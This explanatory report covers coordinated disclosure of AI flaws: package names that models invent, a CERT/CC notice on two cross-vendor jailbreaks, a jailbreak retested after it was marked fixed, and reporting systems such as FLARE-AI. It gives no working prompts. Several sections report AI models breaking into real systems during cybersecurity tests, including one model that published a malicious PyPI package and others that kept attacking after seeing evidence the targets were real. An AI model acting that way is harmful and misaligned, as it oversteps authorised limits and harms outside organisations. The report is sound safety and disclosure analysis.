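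Going by the answers from PyPI Security and Socket, at most 53 of the 104 exposed names could be registered. Some of the private names must be blocked too, but nobody has counted them, and matching by length and frequency doesn't correct for a difference in the share blocked. PyPI Security had also received the exposed names but not the private ones. If it blocked any of them as a result, the disclosure itself made registrations less likely.

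Across both groups, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names in about six months, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. Of the 24 registered names that had never been public, one was used for malware, which npm removed, and another for an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22 packages. Some may be ordinary projects whose developers chose the same obvious name as a model. The registrations still show that leaving a name off a public list does not prevent someone from registering it.

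The rate of about 1% describes one six-month period and could change quickly. Even that rate is enough to affect developers who retrain their models, because each invented name that someone registers becomes a wrong entry in the list of real packages that *LLM Ghostbusters* relies on.

### Suggested names that had already hosted malware

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, had hosted malware before Churilov ran the test. npm had replaced its 13 packages with placeholders, which prevent anyone else from registering the names. PyPI had removed its ten without leaving placeholders, so those names are safe only if PyPI has prohibited them.

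Aikido Security, which sells security software, describes a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened form of a real plug-in's name. A programmer could easily accept the name when a coding assistant proposes it. npm now holds the name. The company thinks someone may have registered it to exploit models' mistakes, but isn't certain. People make the same kind of mistake, so an attacker targeting human typing errors could have chosen many of the same names.

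At least two of the names that had hosted malware came from all five models. They were on Churilov's earlier list of shared names, but the corrected total of 104 excludes them because nobody knows when the removed packages first appeared. It also excludes the npm name with a placeholder, which was on the earlier list, because its package was older than the models' answers. These rules are right for counting names that did not exist when a model produced them, but they exclude some of the shared names with the clearest record of harm. A registry that wants to protect users should therefore also receive the excluded names.

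### What to publish and what to block

Publishing only counts and categories, as Churilov now does, gives attackers no names to register. Readers still learn that the overlap is large, that most of it is on PyPI and that more than half of the names are one character away from a real package. But they can't check the names for mistakes. The earlier total of 127 included 26 correct imports, and many Python programmers would have recognised some of these in a published list, though nobody could have found them from the total alone.

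To avoid printing names that an attacker could use, Churilov also limits the examples to answers in which every invented name belongs to an npm scope that already has an owner, which rules out Python examples.

Security researchers accept that some results must stay private. USENIX, an association for computing research, required authors at its 2025 security conference to make their results public or explain why they could not. The 2024 study of invented names appeared at that conference, and its researchers also offered their full list only to verified colleagues.

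Restricted access of this kind lets a second researcher check the names one by one. But it depends on Churilov, who works alone, decides who counts as verified and answers requests by email. If Churilov stopped answering, nobody else could check the total. An archive or a university could instead hold the data and apply written rules about who may see it.

Others can also repeat the test, since the prompts and code are public. A new run could confirm that the models share many invented names, but checking the figure of 104 requires the original answers.

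The people who receive a disclosure can do some of this checking. In spring 2026, Socket picked out two npm names that should not have been on the list, and Churilov's recheck in November removed the same two. A researcher can also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the list, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash does not reveal the names, but it changes if anyone alters the list, so a later reviewer can tell whether they have the original. It should cover the whole list, because if each name had its own hash, an attacker could guess names and see which hashes matched.

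Full publication makes checking easiest and lets anyone build a defence without asking permission. DepScope's *AI Hallucination Corpus* (2026) publishes 162 invented names from 18 package systems, free for any use, so that researchers can test models and toolmakers can block the names. Most of the names in its preview have come up only once, so each is probably of little use to an attacker. A list of names that five leading models all invent is more useful to one. Publication protects only people whose tools use the list, while a malicious package can reach anyone. It also cannot be undone, as the remaining copy of Churilov's list shows.

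Defenders can instead register the names themselves. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a volunteer explained that two people had registered a large group of names with a shared prefix on PyPI before attackers could. They said they would be happy for an institution to take over. One reply pointed out that mass registration breaks PyPI's rules on names and said the volunteers should ask the administrators to prohibit the names. Another participant objected that anyone with a legitimate project would now need the volunteers' permission, and that an attacker might persuade them to hand over a name.

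Reserving an invented name with an empty package also hides the model's mistake from the programmer, because a lookup finds the package. A developer who retrains a model against the registry would reinforce the invented name. If PyPI prohibits the name instead, the installation fails and the lookup finds nothing.

Blocking by the registry therefore protects the most people and does the least damage to other defences, but a legitimate project may want a blocked name later. A participant in *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry* assumes that blocking names is easy but worries about unblocking them as their maintainers become ready to publish. People at PyPI have to handle such requests by hand. Blocking all 205,474 names from the 2024 study could create a lot more of this work, and new models will invent new names.

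The overlap set is much more manageable. PyPI's existing rules cover most of the Python names on it, and PyPI would need to prohibit at most 41 more to block the rest. That would protect users of all five models, and a registry can do it without publishing anything. The 12 open names on npm would also need to be blocked, but npm would first need a way to receive them.

Publishing a name is much less risky once a registry has blocked it, so a researcher could publish the blocked names as evidence and withhold only the rest. This requires the registry to tell the researcher which names it has blocked, and Churilov has asked PyPI Security for that information.

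## Telling several developers about one flaw

If one jailbreak prompt gets past the safeguards of eight chatbots, someone has to tell all the developers, and each developer then has to change its own product. Nobody can block the prompt for every chatbot at once, the way a package registry can block a package name that models invent.

### A notice about two jailbreaks

CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, took on a case of this kind in March 2025. Two researchers, Dave Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle, had each reported a jailbreak that worked on most leading chatbots with almost identical wording. CERT/CC published its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on 25 April as VU#667211. The notice lists eight services on which the first jailbreak worked: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The second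 worked on all of these except Meta AI.

| Developer | Date of private notice (2025) | Days until publication | Statement recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | No entry |

The publication date was the same for all the developers, but X had only a third as much time before it as the first five. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but nothing in the notice shows that anyone contacted Microsoft.

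DeepSeek replied that the internal details its model had seemed to reveal were made up. It called the reported problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but also names it among the services on which that jailbreak worked. The notice lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown".

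The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) reported in its notice that various developers had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Only DeepSeek's statement is on record, so a customer of another company can't tell whether that company changed anything. The notice also omits model versions and success rates, so nobody could use it to check a repair later. CERT/CC published a short description of each jailbreak but no working prompts. It considered the jailbreaks minor individually, but thought the risk was greater because they affected so many services.

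### A repair that failed a retest

In July 2026, Kuszmar wrote another article on the subject, in IEEE Spectrum. AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* summarises the article, which describes several jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major language models. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, states that two of Kuszmar's seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude, and that Kuszmar reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. It adds that Kuszmar retried one of them, the first jailbreak in the CERT/CC notice, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the same prompts still worked.

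Kuszmar says that nobody at Anthropic answered the reports about this. The company had apparently not responded in public by 5 December either.

One person's retest can't show why the jailbreak still worked. Anthropic may have repaired a model that it later replaced, or added a filter that caught the prompts in one product but not another. The jailbreak may also have worked only some of the time, both before and after the repair.

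When programmers correct a faulty line of ordinary software, the correction normally carries over into later versions, but a repair made by training one AI model may be absent from the next. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, even retraining on the same data changed many of the prompts that worked. Developers therefore have to test each new model for the flaw again.

The test also needs enough attempts. If a prompt still works one time in ten, the chance that 30 attempts all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty refusals in a row are therefore reasonable evidence that the prompt now works less than a tenth of the time on that version, while a single refusal is hardly any evidence. A claim that the flaw is "resolved" is hard to check unless it gives the version, the date and the number of attempts.

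Kuszmar also connects the surviving jailbreak with cases in which Claude broke into outside computer systems during tests. The connection is loose because nobody had to trick those models into attacking. The testers had asked them to attack and had switched off the usual filters against misuse. But the break-ins raise the same problem of telling several developers about one flaw.

### One test environment and four announcements

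Irregular is a security company that tests how well unreleased models can hack. In its *capture-the-flag* exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during such exercises while internet access was mistakenly enabled.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
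| 21 July | OpenAI reveals a separate case, in which its models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic informs Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular informs OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
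| By 7 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents from May |

Anthropic warned Irregular before Irregular warned the developers, although news reports have described Irregular as the source of the warning. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The earliest incident it found dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

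Anthropic could search only its own models' records. Irregular had run tests for all four developers, so it could check whether the others' models had done the same. It told OpenAI within two days. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that all the relevant developers had heard by late July. The warning therefore passed quickly between competitors through their shared contractor, but 50 days separated the first public announcement from the last.

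In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that it waited for its customers to comment before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes, and that all the announcements concern one underlying issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the events should therefore be read as a supplier's problem with one faulty test environment, rather than as four companies losing control of four models, which would suggest a problem with the models' capabilities.

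Much of this was already public in August. OpenAI (2026) included one sentence about related incidents at other developers in the same environment. Meta, in a statement quoted in Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*, compared its case to those of other companies and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as closely similar, and three days later Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) connected three developers to Irregular. Google's involvement was not yet public, nor was Irregular's confirmation that the cases had the same cause.

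The separate announcements also make it difficult to count the victims. Anthropic reported three organisations, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each, for a total of eight. But according to Irregular, several developers' models attacked the same real website, so the total probably includes some organisations more than once. Counting entries in the OECD's incident database would also count Anthropic's incidents twice, because one entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, and another, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers Anthropic alone.

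### What the environment caused and what the models did

Irregular had given a fictional company in the exercise the same name as a real website. The exercise was supposed to run on an isolated network, and Anthropic had told its model that it had no internet access. Irregular and Anthropic both believed this, but the model did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. A model that searched for the fictional company could therefore reach the real website and mistake it for part of the exercise.

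Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved a matching name. In another incident, Claude found instructions from a made-up company to install a Python package that did not exist, and it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. At least one of them was a security company's automatic scanner. Open internet access was the only fault in the environment common to all three incidents.

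Irregular argues that the incidents reveal little about any particular model. The website lacked several common protections, and most leading models could have broken into it easily. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a developer who examines 1,000 simulations has less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident. The models are supposed to be hacking, so most of the records look suspicious, and ordinary security monitoring raises too many alarms to be useful.

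At first, Anthropic also considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. But it later concluded, in a longer assessment, that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The researchers replayed parts of the test records and changed the information the models received. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, usually continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

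The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays, so the first stop may have been chance. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Because the test was the same, the difference must come from the models, although Anthropic is cautious about applying results from a simulation to real systems.

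The UK's AI Security Institute had a comparable problem in late July, but in its own test environment, so Irregular's misconfiguration can't explain it. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise. Two involved an OpenAI model and the others a different developer's. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them how they were allowed to use that access, and considers this a possible contributing cause.

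Isolating the test environment would have prevented the break-ins at Irregular but would not have changed the models' tendencies. The announcements don't allow a fair comparison of the four developers. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies, but the models were in different situations and had different amounts of evidence. To compare them, testers would have to run all four developers' models many times in one safe copy of the exercise.

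Publishing quickly made Anthropic's first account less accurate. Its first search missed some records with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. A developer that waits for such a search will publish a more complete account, but other developers will learn later that they should check their own records.

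### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Irregular already knew whom to contact at each developer, but an outside researcher who finds a shared flaw usually has to work this out. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google) and accept reports only about that developer's products. The other eight accept reports about any AI system.

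| Reporting system | Products covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |

The table shows six of the twelve reporting systems, including those with the shortest and longest forms and all three that permit anonymous reports. A researcher who reports one jailbreak to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC must fill in at least 30 required fields, many of them for the same information. Many AI researchers did not know that some of these systems existed.

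Eight of the twelve systems, including three of the four run by developers, have some arrangement for sharing or coordinating reports with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They suggest that commercial rivalry is one reason.

Short forms encourage people to send reports, but developers often need more detail to reproduce a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people also use it through other companies' products. Most forms have only a field for the model's name or a space for a free description. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finder has made the flaw public or is about to, although recipients said they need this to decide how urgently to act.

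### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a finder write one report and send it to several organisations. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the finder gets guidance on how to reach the proper authorities and can't continue with the ordinary form, because in some places even sending the evidence would be a crime.

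The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the finder's answers. The finder selects the affected products, and FLARE-AI suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that may want the report. It then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the file and send it personally, or choose from a list of dozens of recipients and have FLARE-AI deliver it through the recipients' official channels. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

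In the CERT/CC case, such a report could in principle have reached all the developers on the same day, but someone would still have had to list all the affected products. FLARE-AI can find the right address for a model that the finder names, but it can't detect that another model has the same flaw.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. This improved the form but did not test whether developers fix flaws sooner when they receive reports in this format. The consultation also concentrated on North America and Europe. Seven AI developers took part, but not DeepSeek, Mistral or X, which are three of the seven companies with entries in the CERT/CC notice.

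### Whom to tell and what to withhold

Who should be told about a shared flaw depends on where its cause lies. Irregular could stop the break-ins by switching off the faulty exercise, even if no developer changed its model. A jailbreak requires each developer to act, which is the best argument for notifying all of them.

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each one independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report before publication, the chance of at least one leak is 13% with seven recipients and 64% with 50. A finder should therefore not send working prompts to every organisation on a long list. An incident database can record a flaw without the prompt, but a developer will probably need it to test a repair.

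0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying reports of AI flaws, publishes a summary of its *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* but gives the full prompts only to customers. This limits who sees the prompts, though some customers may not have a good reason to see them. Churilov instead shares raw data with verified researchers, and Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its test records under a written agreement. Such an agreement lets outsiders check the company's account without exposing the organisations that its models attacked. Irregular recommends setting the rules for sharing records before an incident occurs.

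Delaying publication of a report gives developers a chance to act first. CERT/CC published after 50 days, although it had statements from only one of the seven companies. Irregular set no public date and waited for its customers, so the slowest of them determined when everyone else got the full explanation. A fixed date prevents this, but it may arrive before the slowest developer has finished its repair.

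Some finders don't notify any developer. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A finder with a general result, such as that similar models tend to share weaknesses, can reasonably argue that developers already know jailbreaks exist and that private notice would only delay a warning to the public. The argument is weak for a prompt that works on current products, because a developer may not know that this particular prompt works on its model.

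The developer receiving the report can make the same mistake. DeepSeek was probably right that it had received a traditional jailbreak, but that description omits the unusual fact that almost the same wording worked on seven other services.

### When developers need different amounts of time

Suppose three developers with the same flaw need 10, 40 and 120 days to repair it. If the finder publishes everything on day 50, the third developer's users are exposed to a publicly known attack for 70 days. Waiting until day 120 avoids this, but until then users of all three have no warning, so they can't take precautions, and an attacker may discover the flaw independently.

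The finder could publish in two stages. On day 50, the finder would disclose that the flaw exists, which products it affects and which developers have repaired it, but would keep the working prompt private until day 120 or a final date, whichever came first. This would put pressure on the slow developer without giving attackers the prompt, though a description detailed enough to be useful may help a skilled attacker reconstruct it. Each developer's deadline should also be counted from the day it receives the report. By that standard, X had 17 days rather than 50 to deal with the jailbreaks.

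Software built on a common standard has the same problem. Researchers at the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. They told Matthews (2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*) that fixes were available for the five flaws they had named publicly, but that many of those they had reported privately had no fix yet. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the researchers may have waited for the fixes before publishing. The figures are consistent with both explanations, which would support opposite disclosure policies.

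The first developer told about a flaw can also reveal it accidentally. When a company repairs ordinary software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. This is harder with a model available to the public only through a chatbot. But if a developer announces which kind of prompt it now blocks, attackers may try similar prompts on its competitors' models. Developers with the same flaw would therefore have to agree on when to announce their repairs and when to publish the flaw.

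### Models nobody tested and copies nobody can change

CERT/CC contacted Meta 12 days after the first five developers, and X 21 days after that. The notice doesn't explain the delays. Perhaps nobody had yet tried the jailbreaks on those companies' models. Products missing from the notice may have the same flaw without their developers knowing it, because they may not have been tested.

Running one prompt on more models takes little work, so a coordinator could do it before sending the first messages. Knowing how developers built their models would help the coordinator decide which ones to test. If one model learned from another's answers, a flaw in either is a reason to test the other, given what Angell and colleagues found about distillation. But dissimilar models sometimes share jailbreaks too, so the coordinator can't safely test only closely related models. A public notice that leaves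 out the prompt would let any remaining developers ask for it and test their own models.

Flaws are even harder to fix in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral have released such models. A developer can change its own chatbot and publish a corrected version, but it can't alter the copies that people already have. Some of those people will never hear about the flaw. Others may have trained their copies further, so they can't simply replace them with the corrected version.

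Even a copy made from the corrected model can lose the correction, because further training can weaken a model's refusals when the new examples are harmless. There may therefore never be a time when every copy is safe and publishing the prompt does no harm.

A finder can still reduce the risk by telling the companies that run popular open models for customers, since they can filter inputs and outputs. Sites that distribute the models can attach a warning to the affected versions. Hugging Face, the best known of these sites, helped develop FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of tracing a flaw from one model to all the versions that other people have trained from it.
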